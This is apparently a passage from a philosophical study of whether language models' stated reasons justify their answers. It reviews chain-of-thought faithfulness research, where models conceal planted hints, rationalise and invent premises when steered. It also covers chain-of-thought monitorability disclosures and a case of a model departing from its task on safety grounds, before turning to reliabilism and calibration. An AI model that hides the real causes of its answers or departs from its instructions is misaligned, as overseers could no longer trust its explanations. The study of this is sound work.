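On most theories of basing, a conclusion is based on a reason only if the reason helped to produce or sustain it. Researchers can't tell whether this happened from a model's output alone, because the factoring model, the early-verdict model and the agreeing model all write the same sentence about 391. They therefore change something in the prompt, in the written working or inside the network, and check whether the answer changes as one would expect from the explanation.

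### Planting a hint

The simplest method is to give the model a hint and check whether its explanation mentions it. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation would mention it. A single switch might be due to random sampling, so the test needs many questions or repeated runs.

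Turpin, Michael and colleagues used this method in their 2023 paper, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one test, they arranged the sample questions so that the right answer was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A) on the next question, and they wrote plausible arguments for it that didn't mention the pattern. Those models are now several generations old, but in 2025 Chen, Benton and colleagues ran similar tests on reasoning models. According to Cox and colleagues, these models revealed that they had used the hint in fewer than 20% of samples.

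Models also rationalise when nobody has planted anything to influence their answers. Cox and colleagues describe work by Arcuschin and colleagues on pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" Some models lean towards "yes" on both or "no" on both, and justify each answer in their working.

If a hint affects a model's answer and the model doesn't mention it, the explanation has left out a cause, but the stated reasons may still have helped produce the answer. Suppose a user says that 391 is not prime, and this prompts a model to keep looking for factors when it would otherwise have stopped at 13. It finds 17 and 23 and reports them without mentioning the user. The user's remark explains why the model kept looking, but its answer still rests on the factors. A hint towards a wrong answer gives better evidence that the stated reasons didn't produce the answer,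 because no sound reasoning leads there and the hint has to be the main cause. The test can also err in the other direction, since a model may mention a hint that had no effect on it.

### Editing the written working

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues altered a model's written reasoning rather than its prompt. They cut the reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then let the model finish from there. If the answer stayed the same, it apparently didn't depend on the part they altered. They found that larger models' answers sometimes didn't depend on their written reasoning.

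Cox and colleagues ran two versions of this test on their five small models, using 50 questions per task that each model had answered correctly. In one, they replaced the working with three dots and asked for the answer. In the other, GPT-5 made small changes to the working, such as adding a "not", so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. Deleting the working changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models could usually do without it. But they often followed the altered working. Reversal changed more answers than deletion did, and it changed over half of every model's answers on anachronisms, where the model had to notice, for example, that nobody at the battle of Iwo Jima could have spoken into an iPhone.

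The deletion test shows that a model can reach its answer without the working, but the model may still have used the working when it was there. Turri's baseball example illustrated the same limitation.

Both versions also record only whether the answer changed. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured confidence instead. They corrupted one step of the working, removed everything after it, and looked at the margin $m$ by which the network's score for the right answer exceeded its score for the best wrong one. (They scaled the scores so that different models were comparable.) Their measure is the percentage of the margin that the corruption destroys:

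$$\text{NLDD} = 100 \times \frac{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupt}}}{|m_{\text{clean}}|}$$

The result is 75 if the margin falls from 4 to 1, and −50 if it rises from 4 to 6. In the second case, the model became more confident in the right answer after the researchers corrupted its written reasoning.

On school arithmetic problems, Llama 3.1 8B and a DeepSeek model of similar size both scored above 96, so nearly all their confidence depended on the working. On a set of logic puzzles, Llama scored 84.3 and DeepSeek 20.6. Gemma 2 9B got 99% of the same puzzles right but scored −52.5, so the derivations it wrote didn't produce its answers. Some of the drop in confidence that the measure counts as an effect of the error may come from removing the later steps. That can't explain Gemma's result, because Gemma did better without those steps.

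### Reading the answer before the working begins

If a model writes its working to fit a verdict it already has, the verdict should be somewhere in the network before the working starts. Cox and colleagues looked for it at the colon after "Let's think step by step". For 500 training questions, they recorded the activations at that point. They averaged the activations from questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted:

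$$\mathbf{w} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{yes}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{no}}$$

The result $\mathbf{w}$ is roughly the direction in which the activations differ when a "yes" is coming. For each new question, the researchers measured how closely the activations pointed in that direction. They scored the method by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" question gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen "no" question. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

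Averaging their published figures over the five models gives this picture of the four tasks:

| Task | AUC before the working | Accuracy gained from the working | Answers changed by deleting it | Answers changed by reversing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.996 | 1.2 points | 7% | 68% |
| Judging whether behaviour is acceptable | 0.996 | −0.2 points | 1% | 18% |
| Judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible | 0.910 | 9.4 points | 24% | 36% |
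| Logical deduction | 0.748 | 9.7 points | 6% | 32% |

Logical deduction is the exception. A typical question gives the order of three books on a shelf and asks whether the black one is leftmost. Cox and colleagues infer that the models worked out these answers while writing, which would explain the gain in accuracy. But that is hard to reconcile with the deletion test, which changed only 6% of the answers on this task. Perhaps a model can still solve the puzzle without its written working when it has to answer. Or the model may have had the answer from the start, in a form that can't be detected with a single direction.

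Being able to predict an answer from the activations doesn't show that they produce it, any more than a falling barometer produces a storm. So Cox and colleagues added a multiple of $\mathbf{w}$ to the activations at every token the model wrote:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_t = \mathbf{x}_t + \alpha\mathbf{w}$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". As a control, they pushed equally hard in a random direction at right angles to $\mathbf{w}$. This changed up to about half the answers, as expected if a hard enough push makes a model guess. Pushing along $\mathbf{w}$ changed more answers in every case, and many more in the two largest models.

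Some of the altered answers came with false premises that supported them. Asked whether a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi was plausible, one model gave a true premise and the right answer when left alone. When pushed towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and concluded that the sentence was plausible. It seems to have invented this reason to fit the answer it was being pushed towards. In other cases the working stayed correct and only the conclusion changed. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest. Cox and colleagues used a model to judge a random sample of 200 answers. It put 47 in the first group and 40 in the second, while 108 combined false premises with a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

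In the Messi case, the verdict helps to produce the reason, which reverses the order that basing requires. It is less clear how often this happens without interference. The researchers acknowledge that some of the effect may come from forcing the final answer itself, since they kept intervening right up to that point. The experiment does establish that these models can build a reason to suit a conclusion, and that the result can look like an ordinary argument.

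Their one reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B, gave answers that were considerably harder to read in advance than the other models' on every task except anachronisms, where the AUC still exceeded 0.9. Pushing along $\mathbf{w}$ had a negligible effect compared with a random push, even on anachronisms. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models compute more of the answer in their working, because training rewards working that leads to right answers. That is plausible, but they tested only one such model, and they acknowledge that their steering method may not suit it.

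### Swapping activations at one stated step

If editing the text of a step changes the answer, it is still not entirely clear why, because the model may have detected something odd in its transcript. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) left the text alone and changed what the network computed while processing it.

Their problems are chains of lookups among made-up names, so the model can't have learned the answers in training. A problem in their style might list facts including "The teacher of Zorp is Blick" and "The neighbour of Blick is Quent", then ask for the neighbour of the teacher of Zorp. The model has to write "Step 1: Blick", "Step 2: Quent" and then the answer.

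1. The researchers change one fact, so that Zorp's teacher is Dask. The list already says that Dask's neighbour is Fimmel.
2. They run the model on the altered list and record its activations where it writes "Dask".
3. They return to the original list and let the model process "Step 1: Blick", but they put the recorded activations in place of its own at one layer of the network.
4. The model carries on writing. If it now answers "Fimmel", the step has passed its content on to the answer.

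A clumsy intervention might make a model answer wrongly but would be unlikely to produce "Fimmel", so the test is stricter than one that only checks whether the answer changes.

In Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 36 layers, swapping the activations at the eighth layer produced the predicted answer for 76.9% of the stated steps. Inserting the same activations at a random place in the reasoning produced it about 11% of the time. Changing the activations for the underlying fact in the prompt, which should be about as effective as such a swap can be, produced it 83% of the time, so the stated steps had most of the effect on the answer that they could have had.

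Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also edited the text of the same steps, which produced the predicted answer 88.2% of the time. The gap between the text edit and the swap was widest on the easiest problems, at about 20 percentage points on those with two lookups and fewer than 7 on those with six. They conclude that text editing overstates how much a model relies on its written steps and that researchers should treat its results as an upper limit. But the swap may understate this reliance. The word "Blick" is still in the text, and the layers before the swap still process it as "Blick", so the original word can still affect the answer. The true figure for these problems could lie between the two results.

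In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, 68.4% of steps carried the answer on problems with two lookups, but only 29.7% did on problems with six. The larger model stayed between 75% and 79% at every length. These percentages cover only the problems that each model solved in the required format, which were 224 of 250 for the larger model and 120 of 250 for the smaller. On more than a third of the steps in its longest correct solutions, and probably well over half, the smaller model wrote down the right name but reached the right answer without using it, or used it in a form that the swap couldn't alter.

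### Why early verdicts and working steps are compatible

One group of researchers found that models seem to reach a verdict before writing out their reasoning, while the other found that the verdict depends on the written reasoning. The results differ mainly because the groups asked different kinds of question. A small model can often recognise an anachronism or an unacceptable action straight away from what it learned in training. It can't identify the neighbour of the teacher of Zorp that way, because it has to find each name before it can look up the next, and writing the names down is a good way to keep track of them. Of the four tasks, logical deduction is the most like a chain of lookups, and its answers were also the hardest to read from the model before it wrote out its reasoning.

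The two experiments also test different things. Cox and colleagues tested whether the answer was already readable before the working, while Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane tested whether the content of the working affects the answer. An answer can be readable in advance and still depend on the working. On anachronisms, the answer was almost perfectly readable in advance, yet reversing the working changed 68% of the answers. Similarly, a person can be fairly sure of an answer before she checks it and still change her mind if the check contradicts it.

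Whether a model depends on its stated reasons varies with the model as well as the question. Gemma got its logic puzzles right without depending on its derivations, while Llama depended heavily on its own for the same puzzles. Finding that one model's stated reasons produced its answers on one kind of problem therefore supports only a limited prediction about another model or another kind of problem. A capable model may well be able to factor 391 immediately, so that its written search adds nothing, but it would probably have to rely on what it writes to factor a twelve-digit number.

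A model can also depend on considerations it never states. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for these in five open models with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activations into many components, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept. The study compared the components active when a model answered directly with those active when it answered after writing out its reasoning. Removing the components common to both made the answer less probable, while removing other components at random had almost no effect. But the amount of overlap was a poor guide to the size of the effect, since a large effect was only 8% more likely when overlap was high. In a case study, some of the concepts that mattered most to the answer didn't appear in the written reasoning. An explanation can therefore share most of its ideas with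 the process that produced the answer and still omit an important one.

### What researchers can measure in the most capable models

Most of these experiments used small open models because reading or swapping activations requires access to the network itself. Developers of the leading closed models don't generally give outsiders that access, so the evidence about those models is less direct.

Gould and Ward (2026), in *Think Fast*, measured how much models can do without written working. They gave models over 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks, required immediate answers, and estimated how long a person would need for tasks that a model gets right half the time. The figure was over three minutes for GPT-5.5, and it has roughly doubled every year for six years. Their median forecast is that it could pass seven minutes by 2028, though they stress the uncertainty. Three minutes is enough for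 many people to factor 391 by hand. A model with this ability has more opportunity to settle a question first and explain it afterwards. As with the deletion test, though, the model may still use its working when it is free to write some.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) recounts that OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor than those of its previous models. Google DeepMind said that monitoring its Gemini 4 Argon was more challenging than before, but that the model's chain of thought was still legible and informative. Davies and Bearman point out that outsiders would have difficulty replicating these evaluations, which the companies did themselves. Monitoring is also broader than faithfulness, because a chain of thought can help an overseer notice bad behaviour even if it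 describes the model's reasons imperfectly.

More encouraging evidence comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which tests explanations by whether they help to predict a model's other answers. A second model sees a question and the first model's answer, and has to predict how the first model will answer a set of similar questions. It does this once with the first model's explanation and once without. The value of the explanation is the difference in accuracy:

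$$\text{gain} = \text{Acc}_{\text{with explanation}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without explanation}}$$

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, the gain is 10 points. The paper concludes that models' explanations do help, which would be surprising if they were usually unconnected with whatever produces the answers. But the gain depends heavily on which similar questions the predictor is asked about. If a model rejected 391 as a prime and explained that 17 × 23 = 391, a predictor who read the explanation would expect the model to reject 391 again when a user insisted that it was prime. This prediction would be right for the factoring model but not for the agreeing model. If none of the similar questions varied the user's opinion, the agreeing model's explanation would help the predictor as much as the factoring model's.

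*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) classified the written reasoning of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and DeepSeek in cases where the task required them to stay faithful to material they had been given, but they didn't. The reasoning from GPT-4o, now an old model, typically discussed how the documents were organised and never mentioned the departure from the task. Claude's reasoning more often discussed safety, as though that were the task. Anyone who wanted the original task done would object to both, but safety considerations may really have changed Claude's output. If so, its reasoning was a fairly faithful explanation of why it didn't follow instructions.

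### The claim that models systematically lack basing

In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) argues much more generally that language models' outputs systematically lack a proper basing relation, so even when a model has a good explanation and a successful answer, it doesn't have the answer because of the explanation.

His evidence comes from two technical tasks. In the first, a model chose settings for a compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions for a processor, and explained why they would make the code run faster. Its choices helped 72% of the time, but only 41% of its explanations matched the measurements. In one case, the model said that a change would reduce failed lookups in the processor's fast memory. The code sped up slightly, but the rate of failed lookups hardly changed. In the second task, a model adjusted the training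 of a neural network. 90% of its explanations matched the measurements, but only 60% of its actions helped. For example, it correctly diagnosed why one training run had become unstable, but then chose a remedy that didn't work.

Neither result directly shows whether the model based its action on its stated reason. In the compiler case, the model may have chosen the setting because it expected fewer failed lookups. If so, its reason was mistaken but still led to the choice, as with the model that rejects 391 because it thinks 13 × 31 = 391. In the training case, the model may have chosen its remedy because of the diagnosis. A doctor who correctly diagnoses an infection and prescribes an antibiotic that doesn't work has still prescribed it because of the infection. To find out whether the explanation led to the action, one would have to change the explanation and see whether the action changed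 too.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane did that for a different task, and most of the larger model's steps passed. Llama's arithmetic also depended on the steps it wrote out. These results count against the claim, unless "systematically" means something weaker than it appears to. Chacón Sartori concedes that evidence from two domains can establish only that such a failure is possible, not how common it is. Part of the disagreement may also be about the word "basing". He uses it mainly for a link between explaining and acting well. That link is reasonable to want from a system that gives advice, but a belief can be based on a reason without leading to successful action.

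### People who misstate their reasons

People also give reasons that didn't influence them. Gascón (2020), in *Putting Reasons in their Place*, describes two experiments that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977. In the first, shoppers compared four pairs of stockings and chose the best. The pairs were identical, and most people chose the pair furthest to the right. Nobody gave its position as a reason, and when asked, almost everyone denied that position had influenced them. In the second experiment, people watched an interview with a teacher who was warm in one version and cold in another. Those who saw the warm version liked his accent, looks and mannerisms, and most of those who saw the cold version found the same features irritating. They denied that his manner had affected their ratings. Some believed the reverse, that these features had made them dislike him.

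In experiments on what psychologists call choice blindness, people choose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then secretly hands them the other photograph and asks why they chose it. Many don't notice the switch and explain a choice they never made, sometimes by pointing to a feature that only the face they rejected has. The invented premise about Messi is similar, because somebody interfered with the outcome and the model gave a reason that fit it.

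If the stockings' position on the right leads a shopper to believe they are the best made, her belief is unjustified, even if she praises the knit. If a model's verdict has an equally bad basis, it is unjustified too. But these findings show that we can't conclude that models never have justified beliefs just because they sometimes rationalise. By the same reasoning, people would never have justified beliefs either.

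How badly the findings reflect on people depends on how typical the cases are. The stockings offered no good reason for any choice, so something irrelevant had to decide it. But when a person divides 391 by 17 on paper, her conclusion depends on the result. Gascón still thinks the problem is widespread, because Nisbett and Wilson set out to study routine mental processes. Researchers can rerun a model on the same case with one step changed, whereas with people it is hard to do better than compare groups who saw different things. It may therefore become easier to find out why a particular model gave a particular answer than why a particular shopper made a particular choice.

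### When an answer survives its rationalisation

A stated reason that turns out to be a rationalisation doesn't justify the model's answer, but something else might. A person asked why she thinks Canberra is the capital of Australia may say that the parliament is there, although she has simply known it since school. Her belief is still justified by what she learned and remembered. A model may likewise have drawn its answer from information stored in its weights and then composed an argument for it. Cox and colleagues note that this can be efficient, since the model doesn't need to rederive an answer it already has right. Whether stored information can justify an answer depends on how the model acquired it and how reliable it is. The early-verdict model lacks this kind of justification, because its verdict on 391 rests on a crude rule about odd numbers.

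A model's stored information and its stated reason can be the same, as when it silently recalls the factors of 391 and then writes them down. This explanation is faithful, and so not a rationalisation, even though it comes after the answer.

Gascón would go further and let reasons given after the fact justify a belief themselves. He distinguishes reasons that explain why someone holds a belief from reasons that justify it, and he thinks only the second kind matters to justification. Arthur Eddington's 1919 observation that the sun's gravity bends light gave Einstein a good reason to believe a theory he already held, though the observation hadn't led him to the theory. A causal theorist can accept this example by pointing out that a reason may sustain a belief it didn't produce. If the observation had contradicted the theory, Einstein might have had to reconsider it.

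Gascón's view faces a harder case, which he takes from the philosopher Hilary Kornblith. Jim, who sits on a hiring committee, rejects a strong candidate and cites several features of her record. His colleagues point to research showing that people tend to rate women below men with the same credentials. On Gascón's view, the features Jim cites can still be his reasons, and the research casts doubt only on whether they are good ones. He sensibly advises Jim to check whether he has applied the same standards to men. But suppose the features are good grounds for rejecting the candidate, and Jim would have rejected her without them because she is a woman. Then Jim has propositional justification, because there is a good case against her, but he lacks doxastic justification, because his belief isn't based on that case. The agreeing model is in the same position when it cites the factors of 391.

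### What a reader can gain from a rationalisation

A model's explanation can give the person who checks it a justified belief without justifying any belief of the model's. If the agreeing model's reader multiplies 17 by 23 and gets 391, she has an excellent reason to believe that 391 is not prime, and she believes it for that reason. The model wrote the multiplication to please someone, but that doesn't affect her justification, because she is relying on her own arithmetic rather than on the model's honesty or competence.

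This works best when the reason is conclusive and the reader can check all of it. If she can't multiply, or if the stated reason is that a certain drug is safe in pregnancy, she is relying on the model for something she hasn't checked, and then it matters a great deal how the model came to state it.

It also works less well when reasons favour a conclusion without proving it. If Jim looked only for weaknesses in the candidate's record, a colleague who confirms each one will still get a distorted picture. A model that starts from a verdict can select its evidence in the same way. The factors of 391 don't have this problem, since no further fact about the number could outweigh them.

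A reader also cannot count on recognising a rationalisation by its style. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, gave a model questions with their answers and asked it to write working that led from the question to the answer. They measured how many of the answer's distinctive words appeared in the working, and how much seeing the answer reduced the model's uncertainty about each successive word, which indicates how strongly the answer steered the writing. When they told the model not to reveal the answer until the end, fewer of the answer's words appeared and the working looked more like a search for the answer, but the steering increased. Peng and colleagues compare this to the way people who try not to think of something have to keep it in mind to avoid it.

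A reader who can't see how a model arrived at its reasons can still ask it for the case against its conclusion, preferably in a new conversation where no earlier text commits it to a verdict. If the opposing reasons are weak, she has some evidence that the model didn't just select reasons that supported its conclusion.

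## Whether a reliable process is enough

A woman who has known since school that Canberra is the capital of Australia may no longer be able to cite a source for it, yet her belief still seems justified. Goldman (1979) argues in *What Is Justified Belief?* that a belief is justified when the process that produced or sustains it tends to yield true beliefs, a view called process reliabilism. Remembering is such a process, and the believer doesn't have to be able to state a reason. If he is right, a model whose stated reasons are rationalisations could still have a justified belief, provided that the process that actually produced its answer is reliable.

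### Goldman's two rules

Goldman reached his theory partly by considering beliefs that can't be false but still aren't justified. In one example, Nelson comes to believe a complicated mathematical truth through badly confused reasoning. He couldn't have been wrong, since the claim is true whatever anyone thinks, but his belief isn't justified. "391 is not prime" is also a mathematical truth, so if guaranteed truth were enough, the agreeing model would be as justified as the factoring model. Goldman concludes that justification depends on what causes a belief. Guesswork and wishful thinking produce many errors, while ordinary perception, memory and good reasoning mostly don't.

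Reasoning needs separate treatment, because flawless long division gives a false result if one has misread the number. Goldman calls a process conditionally reliable when enough of its outputs are true given that its inputs are true. His basic theory has two rules, and a belief is justified only if it satisfies one of them:

1. A belief is justified if it results from a reliable process that takes no beliefs as inputs.
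2. A belief is justified if it results from a conditionally reliable process, and the beliefs that went into the process are themselves justified.

A belief that satisfies rule 2 can serve as an input when the rule applies again. If the factoring model has beliefs, it forms the belief that the number is 391 by reading the prompt, and rule 1 covers that belief. It then works out that 17 × 23 = 391 and concludes that the number isn't prime. Rule 2 covers both of these steps. If the prompt had said 397 and the model had misread it, the model could have ended up with a justified false belief about the user's number. Goldman accepts such cases. He leaves the required level of reliability vague, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) says it must be well above one half.

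Under Goldman's rules, the conclusion of a long argument can count as justified even though it is probably wrong. Suppose a model gets each step of its working right 95% of the time, independently of the others, and any error makes the final answer wrong. After twenty steps, the chance of a correct answer is $0.95^{20}$, about 0.36, but the answer still counts as justified because each step is reliable enough to pass justification on. Goldman mentions this problem in a note and replies that he is describing our ordinary notion of justification, which people formed without thinking about such chains. That reply is less satisfying for models that write hundreds of steps. Goldman allows that one could strengthen the rules, and requiring the whole chain to be reliable seems the obvious way.

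### Why the theory seems to admit machines

Goldman wanted to say what makes a belief justified without using words such as "evidence" or "reason", which already imply an epistemic evaluation. He therefore defines a process as an operation that turns inputs into outputs, with beliefs as the outputs. The believer need not know that the process is reliable. He rejects one proposed amendment partly because it would require believers to have beliefs about where their beliefs come from, which would exclude animals and young children. He limits processes to events inside the organism's nervous system to separate the handling of information from the outside events that supply it, and one can also make this distinction for a neural network.

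Reliabilism still requires a belief. David Armstrong compared a reliable belief to a thermometer's reading, but a thermometer has no beliefs about the temperature. Reliability therefore can't settle whether models have beliefs, only whether any beliefs they have would be justified.

Šekrst, in *Unjustified untrue "beliefs"*, doubts that models have beliefs in the ordinary sense but compares their predictions to beliefs for the sake of argument. A model's training data and training process would then serve as its justification. On this comparison, a hallucination, such as the statement that the Mona Lisa was painted in 1815, is a prediction that the data doesn't justify. (Šekrst considers the word a misnomer, since a human hallucination is a failure of perception.)

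A reliabilist holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, so checking whether a statement is true doesn't settle whether it is justified. If a model produces plausible references by a process that usually invents them, its belief that a given reference exists is unjustified even when it's true. If a model that is nearly always right about dates gets one wrong, its false belief may still be justified, like a historian's occasional mistake.

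It is also unclear how far back the process goes. Goldman's theory is historical, so the woman's belief about Canberra is justified now because she formed it in a good way and has remembered it since. A network in pretraining doesn't obviously form a belief when it processes a sentence about Canberra. Its weights change, and much later it answers a question. Training might begin the belief's history, or it might only be how the network acquired the process that produces the belief. Lyons notes in *Algorithm and Parameters* that reliabilists also disagree about whether a person must have acquired a process reliably.

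Sanford Goldberg holds that when we believe what someone tells us, our justification depends partly on how reliably that person formed the belief. Hila (2025), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, also considers how justification is distributed across groups of people. If they are right, the justification for a model's conclusions could depend on the reliability of the people who wrote its training text, as well as the reliability of the network.

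### The generality problem

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. Of the 100 questions about factoring, it gets 55 right. It multiplies the factors out on 40 of those 100, and it gets 39 of the 40 right, including the one about 391.

| How one might describe the process | Right answers | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a question | 900 of 1,000 | 0.90 |
| Answering a factoring question | 55 of 100 | 0.55 |
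| Answering a factoring question by multiplying out the factors | 39 of 40 | 0.975 |
| Answering whether 391 is prime by multiplying 17 by 23 | 1 of 1 | 1 |

All four descriptions fit the same answer. The model's belief looks well justified if the relevant process is multiplying out the factors, but it is hardly better than a coin toss if the process is answering a factoring question. On the other 60 factoring questions, the model didn't multiply out the factors and got only 16 right. Until reliabilists say which description counts, we can't use their theory to tell whether the belief is justified.

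This is the generality problem. Goldman noticed it, and Conee and Feldman (1998) developed it into a sustained attack in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*. In their example, Smith looks out of a window and comes to believe there is a maple tree nearby. The events in her eyes and brain happen only once, so they have no success rate. Only a repeatable type of process has one, and those events belong to countless types, such as seeing, identifying a tree, and identifying a tree by the shape of its leaves.

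Conee and Feldman require a principled rule for choosing the process type, and it must give believable verdicts. Picking a type for each case after deciding whether the belief is justified would be like saying that "the suitable type" of horse wins races, then defining that type after each race by the winner's qualities. The rule must also be reliabilist. Sorting all processes into "believing on adequate evidence" and "believing on inadequate evidence" might give good results, but justification would then depend on the evidence rather than on reliability.

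Ordinary descriptions of a process are too broad. A quick glance can justify the belief that there is a tree in the garden, but not a belief about exactly how many leaves it has. The narrowest type, which includes only cases with exactly the same relevant causes and the same resulting belief, fails for mathematics. A process that can only lead to the belief that 391 is not prime is perfectly reliable, because the belief is always true. The early-verdict model and a model that reached the verdict by numerology would then both be as justified as the factoring model.

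Conee and Feldman show that the difficulty also arises outside mathematics. In their example, Jones identifies an elm by counting the notches on a leaf, dividing by six and getting nine, which he takes to be the magic number for elms. The notches happen to be distinctive of elms, so the narrowest type of process he uses is reliable, although his method is nonsense.

### Whether a network's workings could settle which process counts

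Lyons thinks psychology can supply the missing rule. On his account, the relevant type has two components, the algorithm that produced the belief and the values of what he calls parameters. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for getting from inputs to outputs. One can multiply 17 by 23 by looking up the product in a large table, by adding 17 to itself repeatedly, or by the method taught in school. These are three algorithms, even though they give the same product. Parameters are general conditions that affect how the procedure runs, as poor light affects vision and drunkenness affects reasoning. (In machine learning, "parameters" usually means a network's weights, which isn't what Lyons has in mind.)

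This proposal suits language models well, because researchers can examine their algorithms directly. Suppose they find that the written multiplication produced the verdict in 30 of the 40 worked cases, while in the other 10 the network had already recalled the factors. "Answering a question" and "answering a factoring question" would no longer be serious candidates, since each covers several algorithms. Even the figure of 0.975 would combine results from two algorithms. The sampling temperature, the length of the conversation and the space allowed for working might all be parameters in Lyons's sense.

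That would be progress, but researchers would still have to decide when two computations count as the same algorithm. A network runs every question through the same layers of multiplication and addition, yet in enough detail its computation is slightly different for every prompt. Lyons relies on psychologists to choose a sensible level of description, and points out that none of them thinks people recognise ukuleles by one process and candles by another. Researchers who study networks have less of a settled practice to rely on, but experiments could still help. If disabling one component ruins division by 17 and by 19 but leaves the recall of dates intact, there is good reason to treat the divisions as one process and the recall as another.

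James Beebe adds a statistical rule for narrowing the type. The rule starts with every case that uses the same algorithm and divides the cases by any factor that affects the success rate, until no such factor remains. Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson object that the division may continue until it separates true beliefs from false ones. In the invented example, one could divide the 40 worked answers into the 39 right ones and the wrong one. The rule allows this division because it affects the success rate, giving one class a reliability of 1 and the other a reliability of 0. Every true belief would then be justified and every false one unjustified.

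Other reliabilists answer that their critics need a solution too. Juan Comesaña argues that anyone who thinks a justified belief must be based on good evidence has to explain what basing is, and will face something like the generality problem. The cases of the lawyer, the jurors and the tea drinker in the debate about basing support him. So does the case of the model that calls a number composite whenever 17 appears in its working, since one can't tell whether it used the factors badly without deciding which other cases count as using them in the same way. Comesaña's point makes the problem less of an objection to reliabilism in particular, but it doesn't settle whether the model's reliability is 0.55 or 0.975.

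Even a precise description of the process leaves open where and when to measure its success. William Alston suggested measuring it across a wide range of situations of the sort we typically encounter, but "typical" is hard to apply to a system whose users can type anything. In 2019, Alcorn and colleagues tested an image classifier that recognised vehicles perfectly in their usual positions. When they rotated the vehicles, it misclassified 97% of the poses and labelled an overturned school bus a snowplough. Whether such a classifier is reliable depends on how often it will be given images of vehicles in unusual positions. Matthew Frise's "temporality problem" is that reliability also changes over time, as it has with weather forecasts. A model with fixed weights can become less reliable about who holds public office as elections replace officeholders.

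### Calibration

Models often attach a level of confidence to an answer, and one can then ask whether the confidence is appropriate. A model is well calibrated if, of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are right, and similarly for other levels. A common summary is the expected calibration error. Researchers put answers with similar confidence into groups, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

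$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at a confidence of 0.9 and gets 48 right, and gives 40 at 0.6 and gets 26 right. Its accuracy is 0.8 in the first group, where it is overconfident by 0.1, and 0.65 in the second, where it is underconfident by 0.05. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the answers gives an error of 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.08.

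A model can be well calibrated without being reliable. If it answers yes-or-no questions at random, always with a confidence of 0.5, its calibration error over many questions will be close to zero, but it will be wrong half the time. A model that is right 95% of the time but always reports a confidence of 0.7 has a calibration error of 0.25, yet its answers are much more useful. Calibration matters more if the question is whether a degree of belief is justified. The random guesser isn't justified in believing any of its answers outright, but it may be justified in having a confidence of 0.5 in each.

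The generality problem also affects calibration. Suppose a model answers 50 questions about history and 50 about factoring, all at a confidence of 0.8, and gets all the history questions but only 30 of the factoring questions right. Its calibration looks perfect across all 100 questions, but it was underconfident about history and overconfident about factoring.

*The Polite Liar* (2025) uses "calibration" in another sense, for a match between how forcefully a model asserts something and how much evidence it has. A model that says "Your package arrives Tuesday" without access to tracking data fails this test even if the package does arrive on Tuesday. The paper denies that models have beliefs but argues that we can still assess their statements this way. If packages nearly always arrive on Tuesdays, the model might be well calibrated statistically but not in this sense, and it would still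 give the customer the false impression that it had looked up her package.

*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) tested how models' confidence and accuracy respond to different kinds of evidence. Both were high when the prompt contained correct, relevant evidence, and both fell when the evidence was irrelevant. As the paper says, this departs from the probabilistic ideal, since irrelevant information shouldn't change a rational believer's confidence. A reliabilist could still see some good in it, because a model that becomes less accurate ought to become less confident. When pieces of evidence conflicted, the models responded inconsistently. Their good performance with correct evidence suggests some conditional reliability, but users can't count on supplying only correct and relevant evidence.

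Some 2026 experiments with other aims also bear on reliability. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's chains of lookups come close to testing Goldman's conditional reliability, because the prompt contained all the facts. The larger of their two models solved about 90% of the problems and the smaller about half, though answers in the wrong format counted as failures. Sokol and colleagues put models under sustained pressure, which is a very different condition, so such experiments don't yield a single rate of false statements. Šekrst repeats a reported hallucination rate of 3% for GPT-4, now an old model, but such a figure means little unless we know which questions the model was asked.

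Smolin and Wilder found that one degree of belief predicted most of a strong model's decisions. This is not evidence of calibration, because a model's decisions could fit its beliefs even if it consistently gave a probability of 0.9 to diseases that half of the patients had.

### The clairvoyant and the man with the implant

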